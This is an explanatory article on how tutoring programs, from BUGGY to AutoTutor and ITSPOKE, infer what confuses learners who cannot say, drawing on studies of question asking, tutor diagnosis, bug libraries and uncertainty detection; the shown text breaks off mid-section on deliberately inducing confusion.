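# How AI tutors should act when learners cannot say what confuses them

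## Why a stuck learner often has no question to ask

A conversational tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time through dialogue. It sets a problem and replies to what the student writes or says with a question, a hint, a correction or an explanation. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, and most new ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot normally waits for its user to ask something, which suits a student who knows what they are missing. Many confused students don't know, so the tutor has to work out what confuses them from whatever they do say or write.

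Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor marks the answer wrong (the sum is 5/6), and the student types "I don't get it." That message contains no question, and it fits at least six different situations.

### What "I don't get it" can mean

The student may have made a slip, a careless error by someone who knows the right method. In that case, the student added the numerators and added the denominators in a hurry, and the message expresses only surprise at the red mark. A nudge to look again is enough, and a lesson on fractions would waste time.

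The student may instead lack a piece of knowledge. If nobody has taught this student to find a common denominator, 2/5 was a guess. The tutor then has to teach the method, because asking the student to reason it out will mostly produce more guesses.

A misconception is a stable false belief or faulty rule that produces predictable errors. The likely rule in this case is "add the tops, add the bottoms", which treats a fraction as two separate whole numbers. A student who follows it would answer 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5, so a second problem helps to tell a misconception from a slip. Showing the correct method may not dislodge the rule, because the student already has a method and thinks it works. It may help more to show that the rule gives 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 1/2 even though a third has been added.

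A student who notices without help that something went wrong has reached an impasse, a point at which a learner has no next step or sees that a step has failed. The student may still not know where the mistake is. The tutor can go back through the working with the student, line by line, until they reach a line the student cannot justify.

Some students could ask a question but choose not to. A student who knows exactly what is unclear may keep quiet for fear of looking ignorant, and "What don't you understand?" makes it harder to speak up. Offering a choice between two worked answers lets the student show what is confusing without having to admit it. Another student has lost interest and types "I don't get it" as the quickest way to make the tutor do the problem. A full explanation rewards this, so a shorter task or a reason to care about the answer will probably work better.

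These states overlap (a student can hold a false rule and be embarrassed as well), and nothing in the message itself separates them.

### Asking takes knowledge

*To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) starts from an observation at a computing seminar meant for beginners. The beginners asked few questions, while experienced programmers asked so many that they came to dominate the discussion. Miyake and Norman suspected that people generally ask the most questions when the material is slightly beyond what they know, and fewer when it is familiar or far too advanced.

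To test this, they recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them first practised three commands of a simple editor for 25 to 50 minutes. Everyone then worked through a manual for a different editor, spread over 30 cards of one or two sentences each. In both groups, half the students got an easy manual, with plain words and concrete examples first, and half got a hard one that began with abstract concepts in technical language. The students read each card and said aloud every question and thought that came to mind. The experimenter answered no questions, so that all the students had the same information.

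| Average number of questions per student | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Students with practice | 6.5 | 19.1 |

On the easy manual, the novices asked about three times as many questions as the students with practice, but on the hard manual the practiced students asked more. This reversal is more solid than the gap on the hard manual alone, which was only about three questions when individuals typically varied by ten. The novices given the hard manual also happened to be the most talkative group in a warm-up task, and when Miyake and Norman adjusted for talkativeness, the gap widened and became statistically significant. These novices still asked a fair number of questions, sixteen over thirty cards, but they had been told to voice every thought, which ordinary pupils are not.

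Students turned back to earlier cards more often with the hard manual than with the easy one, novices included (2.7 times against 1.3). Miyake and Norman admit that rereading could reflect poor memory as much as effort, but it does not look like boredom. They thought the novices were trying to understand and "simply did not know what they should ask".

Lack of knowledge also makes learners' questions more general, with "I don't get it" at the extreme. *Question asking* describes an experiment by van der Meij in which fifth graders had to give the meanings of words and could ask for help in general or specific terms. When they had to phrase the questions themselves, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more general ones.

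### How often students ask, and what

Students in ordinary classrooms ask so few questions that the tutor's problem hardly arises. *Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) reports a median of three student questions an hour for the whole class, based on counts from classrooms in several countries. In a class of about 27, that is 0.11 questions per student per hour, or one every nine hours.

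They then transcribed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods, and 22 in which high-school students tutored seventh graders who were having trouble with algebra. Each tutored student asked an average of 26.5 questions an hour, roughly 240 times the classroom rate per student. Part of the difference is that a tutored student doesn't share the hour with classmates, but one student with a tutor still asked nearly nine times as many questions as an entire class.

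The quality of the questions was less impressive. Graesser and Person rated them on Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of how much thinking a task demands. The lowest level, which covers knowledge of terms, facts and general principles, accounted for 92% of them. Only 2 or 3% spelled out fully what the student wanted to know. About 7 or 8% of the questions counted were statements such as "I don't understand main effects", an example that at least names a topic. Students asked most of their questions to confirm something they already believed. About 29% addressed a gap or contradiction that the student had noticed, so students do catch some of their own confusion.

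A tutor cannot judge understanding by counting questions. In the first half of the research methods course, students with lower exam scores tended to ask more questions (a correlation of −0.56, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). In the second half, the number of questions was barely related to scores, but students with higher scores tended to ask a larger share of why, how or what-if questions (a correlation of 0.47). The topics had also changed by then, which may explain the difference.

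Graesser and Person name three barriers to asking. Students struggle to notice gaps in their knowledge, they worry about how a question will make them look, and they have seen few good questions to imitate, since only about 4% of teachers' questions require much thought. One-to-one tutoring lowers the social barrier. A chatbot tutor such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo may lower it further, because no person is listening. But a student still has to know what to type. Some students don't ask even when they could get help with one click, which researchers on tutoring software call help avoidance.

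### Why "Do you understand?" is a poor test

A tutor can try to find the confusion by asking about it. *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) reanalyzed the 44 undergraduate sessions and found that 35% of the tutors' questions were of the type "Do you understand?" or "Okay?". Students answered yes to 57% of these questions and no to 7%, and gave no answer to the rest.

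How often students said they understood was almost uncorrelated with their exam scores (0.07). Students who more often said they did not understand tended to score higher (0.42). A tutor who moves on after a yes and explains after a no will therefore tend to explain more to the students who need it least.

Graesser and Person offer three reasons why students say yes to "Do you understand?" when they don't: they are being polite, they want to avoid looking ignorant, or they have not noticed their confusion. Changing the tone won't help with the third, because the question relies on students to diagnose themselves. Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001) likewise point out in *Learning from human tutoring* that the question asks students to evaluate their own understanding, which the tutor has still not checked.

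Tutors could learn more from students' answers to questions about the material than from whether students said they understood. Person and colleagues found a correlation of −0.52 between exam scores and the share of a student's answers that were wrong, vague or missing. The study had 27 students, and only a tenth of the exam items covered material from the sessions. It shows which signals go with being a strong or weak student in general, but not whether a particular student who said yes had understood. Still, it favours giving a student 1/4 + 1/5 and checking the answer over asking whether fractions now make sense.

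### How well human tutors judge

An attentive tutor might still notice confusion that a student cannot ask about. *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) tested this directly with eleven biology or nursing undergraduates, who taught eighth graders about the circulation of the blood. Twice during a session, the student drew and explained the path of the blood through the body, while the tutor drew and explained what they thought the student believed. The researchers then compared the student's account with the tutor's in the 15 tutor-student pairs for which the recordings had worked.

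The tutors were moderately good at noticing missing knowledge but very bad at noticing incorrect ideas. When a student lacked one of 38 correct pieces of knowledge, the tutor knew it 63% of the time, but tutors spotted only 7% of the students' incorrect ideas. Similarly, they judged a student's overall picture of the circulation correctly 82% of the time when the student had the right picture, but 15% of the time when the student had a different one. The 82% is weak evidence of skill, because the tutors assumed the right picture in 77% of all cases, and a tutor who always assumed it would be right about every student who had it.

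Each tutor taught one student freely, then taught a second using only neutral prompts to explain more. The tutors found 13% of the students' incorrect ideas when using prompts and none when teaching freely. This hints that tutors learn more by getting students to talk than by talking themselves. But only five of the 15 pairs came from free tutoring, and the prompting always came second, after the tutors had some practice.

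According to *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011), Chi, Siler and Jeong found in a longer analysis in 2004 that tutors overestimated what students had right and underestimated what they had wrong, and attributed this to tutors starting from their own correct understanding. Those tutors were university students, so Herppich and colleagues repeated the drawing task with 21 biology teachers, who averaged 13 years of experience, and 25 university students. Each taught one seventh grader.

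On a scale from 0 to 11, where only 10 and 11 represent a correct understanding of the circulation, the seventh graders averaged 7.9 at the end of the session, while their tutors' estimates averaged 10.1. The typical tutor therefore finished the lesson wrongly believing that the student had understood. Experience helped less than expected, as teachers were not significantly more accurate than university students. Teachers did have a better sense of their own reliability. Those who were more confident in their judgement were more accurate, whereas confidence and accuracy were unrelated among the university students.

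Chi and colleagues describe an earlier close analysis of one student's physics tutoring sessions. On one problem, the student showed confusion six times, and the tutor passed over five of them to continue a planned lesson about force diagrams. Over three problems, the student gave up two of seven misconceptions. This is a single case, but it shows that a tutor can miss confusion by following a plan as well as by misjudging the student.

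### Two decisions, and how to tell whether they were good

A tutor facing the student who answered 2/5 must decide how to find the confusion and when to give an answer or explanation. Finding the confusion involves choosing which problem to set, what to ask, and how much to read into the reply. The tutor may also withhold an answer or explanation so that the student does more of the thinking. This makes sense after a slip, but much less sense if the student has never met common denominators, so the choice depends on the diagnosis. Even with a perfect diagnosis, it is hard to know when giving help improves learning and when withholding it does, a problem researchers call the assistance dilemma.

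Transcripts alone cannot show which choices work. Graesser and Person say their correlations do not establish whether good questions cause good results, since able students may produce both. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning students by chance to the tutor or to an alternative, such as ordinary lessons. With enough students, the two groups start out much alike, so a later difference larger than chance would produce suggests that the tutor caused it.

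Trials usually report that difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average:

effect = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ SD

If the averages are 66 and 60 and the SD is 15, the effect is 0.4 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to above about 66% of it. Graesser and Person cite a pooled analysis of 52 studies in which human tutoring beat conventional classes by 0.4 SD. Chi and colleagues give a range of 0.4 to 2.3 SD. They note that the famous figure of about two SD falls to about one after allowing for tutors being able to stay on a topic until the student has mastered it. An effect size therefore means little unless we know what the comparison group received.

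The timing of the test and the help students get also matter. A score from assisted practice reflects the work of both student and tutor, so a student who writes 5/6 after four hints may have understood the method or may have copied the last hint. A delayed unaided test, taken days or weeks later without the tutor, shows whether the student has retained the method. A student who then answers 9/20 for 1/4 + 1/5 has retained it, but one who answers 2/9 is still adding the numerators and the denominators, even if the practice scores were good.

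## How BUGGY inferred faulty rules from wrong answers

A wrong answer can reveal a faulty rule that the student cannot put into words. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton wrote a program called BUGGY that looked for such rules in children's arithmetic. It worked from the children's answers alone, so they did not have to explain themselves or ask anything.

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his mistakes were random. The researchers thought so too, until they noticed how many ones his answers contained. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191 instead of 4803, because 5 + 8 = 13 gave him a 1 in the units and 9 + 8 = 17 gave him a 1 in the hundreds.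 That sum came from a word problem he had worked out on scratch paper, so the teacher saw only a wrong answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well. The boy made the same mistake in multiplication, writing down the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48. Brown and colleagues concluded that students are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

### Running a faulty procedure

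Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, represent a skill as a network of small procedures that call on one another. Column subtraction needs procedures for taking the difference of two digits, deciding when to borrow, taking one from the next column, and handling a zero in that column. A bug is a faulty version of one of these procedures. A computer can run the network with the faulty version swapped in and print the answers that a pupil with that bug would give. In one common bug, the pupil borrows from a zero by changing it to a nine but forgets to take one from the column to its left. On 207 − 128, this gives 179 instead of 79.

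The program diagnoses a pupil by searching for a bug that produces the same answers as the pupil. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accept that a pupil has a bug only if it reproduces the pupil's answers to an entire test, including the exact wrong digits, which makes a chance match very unlikely. The search is harder because pupils quite often have two or more bugs at once. The researchers had observed 89 subtraction bugs by the end of 1979, which make 3,916 possible pairs.

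Brown and Burton tried the system on 20,000 test items from 1,300 schoolchildren. BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, later analyzed the work of thousands of pupils. When no known bug explained a pupil's errors, the researchers studied the pupil's work by hand and added any new bug to the catalogue. By 1980, Brown and VanLehn write, the catalogue accounted for "a substantial number of student errors" and researchers were finding few new bugs.

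### Choosing the next problem

A whole test takes time, and a tutor in conversation may have only one or two answers to go on. Suppose a pupil answers 37 for 50 − 27 instead of 23. Two bugs in the catalogue would produce this answer. Some pupils always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top, so they turn 0 − 7 into 7 − 0. Others generally borrow correctly but believe that zero minus any number is that number. Both groups write 7 in the units and 3 in the tens.

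The next problem could be 52 − 27. A pupil with the smaller-from-larger rule answers 35. A pupil with the zero rule finds no zero on top, borrows as usual and answers 25, which is correct.

Bayes' rule shows how far each answer should shift the tutor's opinion. It raises the probability of an explanation that predicted the answer well and lowers the probability of one that predicted it badly:

P(rule | answer) = P(answer | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(answer)

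To use it, the tutor needs a slip rate and a starting estimate of how likely each rule is. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the class use the correct method, 12% the smaller-from-larger rule and 8% the zero rule. Suppose also that pupils slip on one problem in ten, and that a slip is equally likely to produce any of ten other answers. A pupil then gives the answer their rule predicts with probability 0.9, and each of those ten other answers with probability 0.01.

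The answer 37 therefore has a probability of 0.01 under the correct method and 0.9 under each faulty rule. Multiplying these probabilities by the starting estimates gives 0.008 for the correct method, 0.108 for smaller-from-larger and 0.072 for the zero rule. Dividing each product by their total, 0.188, gives the new probabilities. The same steps apply to the answer on 52 − 27.

| Pupil's rule | At the start | After 37 on 50 − 27 | If the pupil then answers 35 on 52 − 27 | If the pupil then answers 25 on 52 − 27 |
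|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 80% | 4% | under 1% | 10% |
| Smaller from larger | 12% | 57% | 99% | 1% |
| 0 − n = n | 8% | 38% | under 1% | 89% |

The answer 37 makes a slip unlikely but doesn't help distinguish between the two faulty rules. Smaller-from-larger is still one and a half times as likely as the zero rule, as it was at the start. Whatever the pupil answers to 52 − 27 will show almost conclusively which rule they are using. If the pupil answers 25, the probability of the zero rule rises from 38% to 89%, even though the answer is correct. A tutor that only counted right and wrong answers would treat 25 as a sign that the pupil had recovered.

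Other problems would have helped less. On 70 − 46 both faulty rules give 36, so the tutor could rule out a slip but not tell which rule the pupil was using. On 68 − 25 no borrowing is needed, so both rules give the correct answer, 43. The tutor should look for a problem on which the likely explanations predict different answers. The pupil doesn't have to explain anything, so this works even for a child who is unaware of believing that 0 − 7 is 7 but can still work out 52 − 27.

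Brown and VanLehn say that even expert teachers find it extremely difficult to devise a highly diagnostic set of problems. A program has an advantage because it can run each bug. Brown and Burton used their network both to generate diagnostic tests and to judge how well existing exams could distinguish between bugs.

The calculation is also limited to the explanations on the list. If the pupil follows a rule that is not on the list, the probabilities will still add up to 100%, and the tutor may become confident in the wrong diagnosis.

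### Why bugs change from day to day

Brown and VanLehn had assumed that a bug in a pupil's arithmetic would be as stable as a bug in a computer program. Then they saw pupils who had one consistent bug on a test and a different one on another test a few days later. They call this bug migration and recall reacting to its first signs with "shock and disbelief". Other pupils switched between bugs in the middle of a test. DEBUGGY gave those pupils no diagnosis because no single bug fitted their whole test.

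Brown and VanLehn explain these bugs with repair theory. Suppose a pupil who has never learned when to borrow, or has forgotten, tries 52 − 27. Following an incomplete procedure, the pupil tries to take 7 from 2, can't, and reaches an impasse. The pupil then improvises a repair to carry on, whereas a typical computer program would stop. Different repairs produce different bugs.

| Repair | What the pupil does about 2 − 7 | Answer to 52 − 27 |
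|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | Leaves the units blank | 3 in the tens, nothing in the units |
| Quit | Gives up on the problem | None |
| Swap the digits | Works out 7 − 2 | 35 |
| Go back to counting | Reasons that taking seven apples from two leaves none | 30 |

A pupil who forgets the repair after the test may improvise a different one next time, so the visible error changes even though the gap in their knowledge stays the same. Such a repair is systematic while it lasts, but it is not a misconception, if that means a stable false belief. Some pupils do seem to memorize their repairs, since Brown and VanLehn found the same bug in some children several months apart. Because a pupil's repair can change, a tutor has reason to set 52 − 27 straight after 50 − 27 rather than the following week.

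The theory predicts that students will switch between bugs only when those bugs are repairs to the same impasse. When Brown and VanLehn published, their evidence for this consisted of anecdotes and a few cases of switching they had found by hand. They had better evidence that the theory could predict which bugs exist. It generated 33 subtraction procedures. Researchers had observed 16 of them when the theory was first tested in September 1979, and 21 by that December. Of the rest, one was correct, and one was so absurd that the experts did not believe any child would use it.

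Those 21 bugs were less than a quarter of the 89 in the catalogue. For example, the theory could not produce the zero rule, because a pupil who knows how to borrow should not get stuck on 50 − 27. Brown and VanLehn tentatively suggest that a pupil who follows this rule has discovered that you cannot borrow from a zero and wrongly concluded that you cannot borrow *into* one either.

### What a library of bugs costs

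BUGGY could recognize only bugs that someone had already described. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues, who studied errors in adding and subtracting negative numbers, point out that researchers must thoroughly analyze the errors in a subject before they can build a network like BUGGY's. For subtraction alone, that meant studying thousands of tests.

*Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) describes the work involved. Nicolson, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, worked with an experienced teacher to develop SUMIT, a program for practising school arithmetic. They spent three years studying how schools taught the subject, then used a version without diagnosis to collect a large set of children's mistakes, which they sorted by hand. The finished program could diagnose up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. The most common subtraction bug in their records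 seemed to occur only on the computer, so a library compiled from paper tests would not have included it. Partway through borrowing, children subtracted the digits in the tens column when they should have taken one from the top digit.

Later researchers tried to do without the library. Ohlsson (2015) describes tutors that contain constraints expressing correct knowledge of the subject. These tutors react when a pupil's work breaks a constraint, so their designers do not have to list faulty versions of the skill. Feldman and colleagues, in *Automatic diagnosis of students misconceptions in K-8 mathematics*, also aimed to reconstruct the faulty procedure, as BUGGY had, but their program inferred it from pupils' answers. They tested the program on about 300 pupils. Language models are a more recent alternative and can propose a misconception without a handwritten list.

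### Whether the diagnosis improves the teaching

Diagnosing a pupil's bug is worth the effort only if knowing the bug helps a tutor teach better. BUGGY and DEBUGGY could not show whether it does, because they diagnosed pupils but did not teach them. Nicolson remarks that nobody had turned the work into a fully interactive tutor for school arithmetic.

The main challenge came from *Studies of Diagnosis and Remediation with High School Algebra Students*, which Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues published in 1989. By Nicolson's account, they ran three studies in which human tutors helped students who had made errors in linear algebra. Some tutors identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong, which the researchers called model-based remediation. Others explained the correct procedure again, whatever the error. A control group got no remediation. The two kinds of help were equally effective,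 and both were more effective than none. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that, for skills taught mainly as rules and procedures, "remedial reteaching appears to be as effective as model-based remediation", and that traditional teaching software should therefore do as well as an intelligent tutor.

Nicolson's account gives no group sizes or scores for these studies. Without them, it is hard to know whether the two methods were really equal or the studies were too small to detect a difference.

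Repair theory suggests one way the result could be true. If a pupil uses the smaller-from-larger rule as a repair because they don't know when to borrow, a second lesson on borrowing teaches them that, and they no longer need the repair. The tutor would not have to know which repair the pupil had chosen. This reasoning works less well for the zero rule, because a pupil who follows it can already borrow on 52 − 27 and may not see that the lesson also applies to 50 − 27.

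Nicolson compared two versions of SUMIT. One class of nine-year-olds took a subtraction test on paper, and Nicolson split them into two groups matched on their scores. Each child then had two 30-minute sessions with the program. After an error, the diagnostic version gave a short message about the likely cause, such as a reminder to include the 1 carried from the units. The other version sounded a warning tone and told the child to try again. Both versions explained the correct method on request or after three errors.

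On a second paper test, the diagnostic group improved by 0.75 SD and the other group by 0.30 SD, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The number of bugs did fall significantly more in the diagnostic group once Nicolson excluded children who were already at or near full marks. Most of the benefit went to a few children who had started badly, including one who went from 5 out of 30 to 30 out of 30.

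This is encouraging, but it does not overturn the algebra result. Nicolson argues that diagnosis was the only difference between the versions. But a reminder to add the carried 1 also tells the child what to do next, so the diagnostic group received more useful help sooner. The other group was told "try again", whereas the algebra students in the reteaching condition had a tutor explain the whole procedure.

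Nicolson offers several reasons why the results might differ. Human tutors vary more than a program does, which could have hidden an effect in the algebra studies. SUMIT's diagnoses drew on errors that children had made with the same kind of program. Its messages were also brief, whereas model-based remediation was slow and left less time for teaching the correct method. Experience with a series of tutoring programs led Anderson, Corbett and colleagues to favour immediate feedback in short, directed error messages, which lends some support to this last point. Finally, stronger students may make mostly slips, which they can correct once they know that something is wrong. Nicolson suspects that weaker students who hear only that they are wrong may invent a faulty repair that is hard to unlearn.

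Durlach and Ray (2011) take a more favourable view of diagnosis in *Designing Adaptive Instructional Environments*, a review for the US Army that recommends tailoring feedback to the type of error. Their evidence cannot show how often this fails, because they selected 20 papers that had all found a benefit from adapting instruction to the student. Many of the experiments also combined several techniques. They say it is well established that students learn more from feedback on their particular error than from hearing only whether they were right. That supports explaining to a pupil who answers 35 why 2 − 7 cannot become 7 − 2, rather than only marking the answer wrong. The algebra studies were a harder test because they compared this kind of feedback with another lesson on the correct method.

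## How AutoTutor drew out what students left unsaid

BUGGY compared a pupil's digits with the digits that each bug would produce. A tutor that asks for an explanation gets sentences instead, and usually too few. AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and others at the University of Memphis began developing in 1997, asks questions about computers or physics that take three to seven sentences to answer well. *AutoTutor's Coverage of Expectations during Tutorial Dialogue* (Graesser, Olney and colleagues, 2005) reports that students' first answers typically run to one or two sentences. The program spends the rest of the conversation trying to draw out the missing sentences.

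AutoTutor is designed to copy ordinary human tutors, who rarely use sophisticated methods such as true Socratic questioning. These tutors usually have an answer in mind, coax the student towards the missing parts, and correct errors as they come up.

### Comparing the student's words with a list

In one physics problem, a light car and a massive truck collide head-on. AutoTutor asks students which vehicle is subject to the greater impact force, which one's motion changes more, and why. It stores three points a good answer should contain: the vehicles exert equal forces on each other, those forces act in opposite directions, and the same force accelerates a lighter object more. It also stores five likely misconceptions, such as the idea that a lighter object exerts less force than a heavier one.

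The program compares the student's words with both lists. It uses latent semantic analysis (LSA), a statistical method that learns from a collection of texts which words tend to occur in similar contexts. For physics, the collection was a textbook, ten articles and AutoTutor's own teaching script. LSA turns any passage into a list of 300 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. The match between an expected point E and the student's input I is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

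match = cos(E, I) = (E · I) ÷ (|E| × |I|)

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the passages have little in common. AutoTutor counts a point as covered once the score reaches a threshold, which has ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 across versions. If the student's words match a misconception closely enough, the program corrects it and carries on.

When a student's answer leaves out a point, AutoTutor begins with a pump, an open request such as "What else?". If that fails, it gives a hint, then a prompt, which is a sentence with a word left out. It picks a prompt whose answer is a word the student has not yet used. As a last resort, it states the point itself.

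The constructed example below shows these moves with a student who says almost nothing. Nobody can work out an LSA score by hand, so it uses word overlap, a simpler measure that Graesser and colleagues tested alongside LSA:

match = 2C ÷ (A + B)

A is the number of key words in the expected point, B is the number of content words the student has written so far, and C is the number of words that appear in both. The point about equal forces has four key words (magnitude, force, object and equal), so A is 4. Suppose the threshold is 0.60.

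| Tutor's move | What the tutor asks or states | Student's reply | Match so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which vehicle feels the greater impact force, and why? | "not sure" | 0 |
| Pump | What else can you say? | "they crash" | 2 × 0 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0 |
| Hint | What do you know about the forces in a collision? | "big force" | 2 × 1 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.29 |
| Prompt | The forces that the two objects exert on each other are …? | "equal" | 2 × 2 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.50 |
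| Prompt | They are equal in …? | "dunno" | 0.50 |
| Statement | The two forces are equal in magnitude. | None | 0.50 |

The tutor's final statement doesn't raise the score, because only the student's words count. The tutor has drawn out "force" and "equal", but the student may have guessed "equal". With a threshold of 0.40, the program would have marked the point as covered as soon as the student answered "equal", even if the student still thought the truck hit harder.

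In real sessions on computer literacy, the average LSA score rose from 0.27 after the first turn to 0.76 after the sixth. Graesser and colleagues take this as evidence that LSA can track an answer as it develops. But some of the rise comes from the design, because the score is cumulative and the program keeps prompting students for the missing words.

### What the matching missed

LSA was better at judging long answers than short ones, so the program was least reliable with quiet students, who give only short replies. LSA's scores for whole essays correlated at about 0.50 with experts' ratings, while two experts' ratings correlated at about 0.65 with each other. Graesser and colleagues then had a physicist rate 125 pairs, each made up of a student's reply to a hint and the point it was meant to express. LSA's scores correlated with these ratings at only 0.29, compared with 0.39 for plain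 word overlap.

LSA also ignores word order, so "the truck pushes the car harder" and "the car pushes the truck harder" get the same score.

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) describes a safeguard in the physics version. Before leaving a problem, the program picked one of the likely misconceptions at random and asked a question designed to expose it, in case the matching had missed it. This was a better check than asking students whether they understood, but it tested only one misconception per problem. The program then invited the student to ask a question, but students rarely did.

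Graesser and colleagues found that AutoTutor adjusted how much it told students. It tended to give more hints to those who knew more physics and to state more points for those who knew less. This is sensible if weaker students lack the knowledge to answer, but it also means the program did more of the explaining for the students who said least.

### Talking to a tutor or reading

VanLehn and colleagues cite two studies of computer literacy in which AutoTutor's students beat textbook readers by 0.28 and 0.23 SD on questions that required deeper understanding. They found a larger effect, 1.02 SD, in physics among students who had already taken a college course. On a multiple-choice test, the 32 students who used AutoTutor improved from 60% to 73%. The 16 who read a textbook went from 57% to 59%, and the 19 who received no instruction stayed at 63%.

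Reading the textbook was thus about as useful as doing nothing, so it was easy to outperform. AutoTutor's students also spent about two hours on the material, while the readers spent 80 minutes. The groups' essay scores did not differ reliably. The textbook also covers other topics, and its readers did not have to answer any questions, so the lack of conversation was not the only difference from AutoTutor.

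VanLehn and colleagues report seven physics experiments, including the textbook comparison. The other six compared tutoring with reading that matched it more closely. In most of these, every student wrote an answer to a problem such as the one about the car and truck. Some students then discussed it with a tutor, while others read short lessons on the same points and revised their answer. Everyone finished by studying a model answer. The tutors were human physics instructors, AutoTutor, and Why2-Atlas, a program that led students through planned lines of questioning. The researchers rewrote Why2-Atlas's dialogues as continuous text to make the lessons.

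| Students | Level of the material | Tutors | Result compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken college physics (experiments 1 and 3) | Written for them | Human, Why2-Atlas and AutoTutor in the first; AutoTutor alone in the third | No reliable difference |
| No college physics (experiment 4) | Too advanced | Human only | Spoken tutoring ahead by 1.64 SD, typed tutoring by 0.80 SD |
| No college physics (experiment 5) | Too advanced, but shorter | Human, Why2-Atlas and AutoTutor | No reliable difference overall; among weaker students, human tutoring ahead by 0.69 SD |
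| No college physics (experiments 6 and 7) | Written for beginners | Why2-Atlas and AutoTutor | No reliable difference on multiple-choice or essay tests |

In the first experiment, the average score of the 86 students who finished rose from 65% to 77%, with no reliable difference between the groups. Not counting time spent waiting for replies, the readers took about one hour, students with human tutors two, and students with computer tutors nearly three. The third experiment included an unaided test a week later, on which AutoTutor's students scored 73% and the readers 67%. With only 62 students, that gap could be due to chance. But AutoTutor was ahead on 14 of the experiment's 17 measures, so it may have had a small advantage.

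Dialogue clearly helped when the text was too hard for students to follow alone. VanLehn and colleagues explain this using the zone of proximal development, meaning what a learner can do with help but not alone. For example, the lessons assumed that readers knew how to analyze horizontal and vertical motion separately. A human tutor could notice when a beginner didn't know how and explain it. Spoken tutoring in experiment 4 also took nearly twice as long as reading, but in experiment 1 the extra time with a tutor gave students no advantage.

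VanLehn and colleagues present this as a finding about tutorial dialogue in general, yet nearly all the evidence for a benefit comes from human tutors. Among the weaker students in experiment 5, those with a human tutor scored 62% on the multiple-choice test after adjustment for their starting scores. Why2-Atlas's students scored 59%, but there were only seven of them, too few to show whether that program helped. AutoTutor's students scored 46%, the same as the readers, so it had no measurable advantage for the students who most needed a tutor. This is probably because AutoTutor was built to draw out the points on its list, and these students lacked some of the knowledge those points depended on.

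Some of the benefit of dialogue may come from the questions rather than the conversation. VanLehn and colleagues review a study by Craig and others in which students learned as much from watching a computer tutor lecture as from talking to it. When the researchers added probing questions to the lecture, students learned more than from the tutoring. Questions were not always necessary, though, since in experiment 6 students who only read the lessons and model answers did as well as those who also wrote their own answers.

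### Looking for doubt in a correct answer

AutoTutor looked for missing or wrong ideas, but a student can also give a correct answer without being sure of it. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman of the University of Pittsburgh studied this with ITSPOKE, a version of Why2-Atlas that students spoke to. They explain in *Student Uncertainty* that most tutoring systems respond only to whether an answer is correct, so a hesitant "equal?" gets the same reply as a confident "equal". In a study with 60 students, who each took part for about two and a half hours, they tested whether it would help to treat uncertainty as an impasse. This means assuming that a student who says "equal?" still needs help with the idea, even though the word is right.

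*Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) describes a test in which a hidden person interpreted each student's answer and marked whether the student sounded uncertain, so that speech recognition errors would not spoil the results. The tutoring program then responded. The researchers compared two ways of giving uncertain students additional teaching, one more complex than the other, and found that responding to uncertainty could significantly improve performance.

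That result shows that responding to doubt helps when a person detects it, but a program has to detect it from clues such as tone of voice, word choice and the preceding conversation. Forbes-Riley and Litman later tested a fully automatic version. It also improved performance, but their error analysis in *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (2011) found difficulties in detecting and responding to students' states during a live conversation. When a program detects doubt that isn't there, it gives a confident student an explanation they don't need, and when it misses doubt, it treats a lucky guess as knowledge.

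AutoTutor's developers built a version that tried to detect a wider range of feelings, including confusion, frustration and engagement, from students' facial expressions, posture and conversation with the tutor. Useful clues in the conversation included whether students' answers matched the expected points, how fluently they wrote and how much hinting they needed, so a tutor without a camera can still look for signs of these feelings.

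Sidney D'Mello and Graesser then compared the ordinary AutoTutor with a supportive version that sympathized with struggling students and blamed the difficulty on the material. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from the supportive version, by 0.71 standard deviations, but only in their second session. Students who already knew a lot did not benefit and sometimes learned less, so a tutor should not assume that reassurance helps everyone. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from detecting emotions and how much from kinder wording.

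### Confusing students on purpose

D'Mello and Graesser (2014) trace confusion to moments when something does not fit, such as an impasse, an anomaly or a contradiction. A tutor can create such a moment deliberately. In the car and truck problem, the tutor might say the forces are equal while a second computer character says the truck's force is greater. The tutor would then ask the student who is right.

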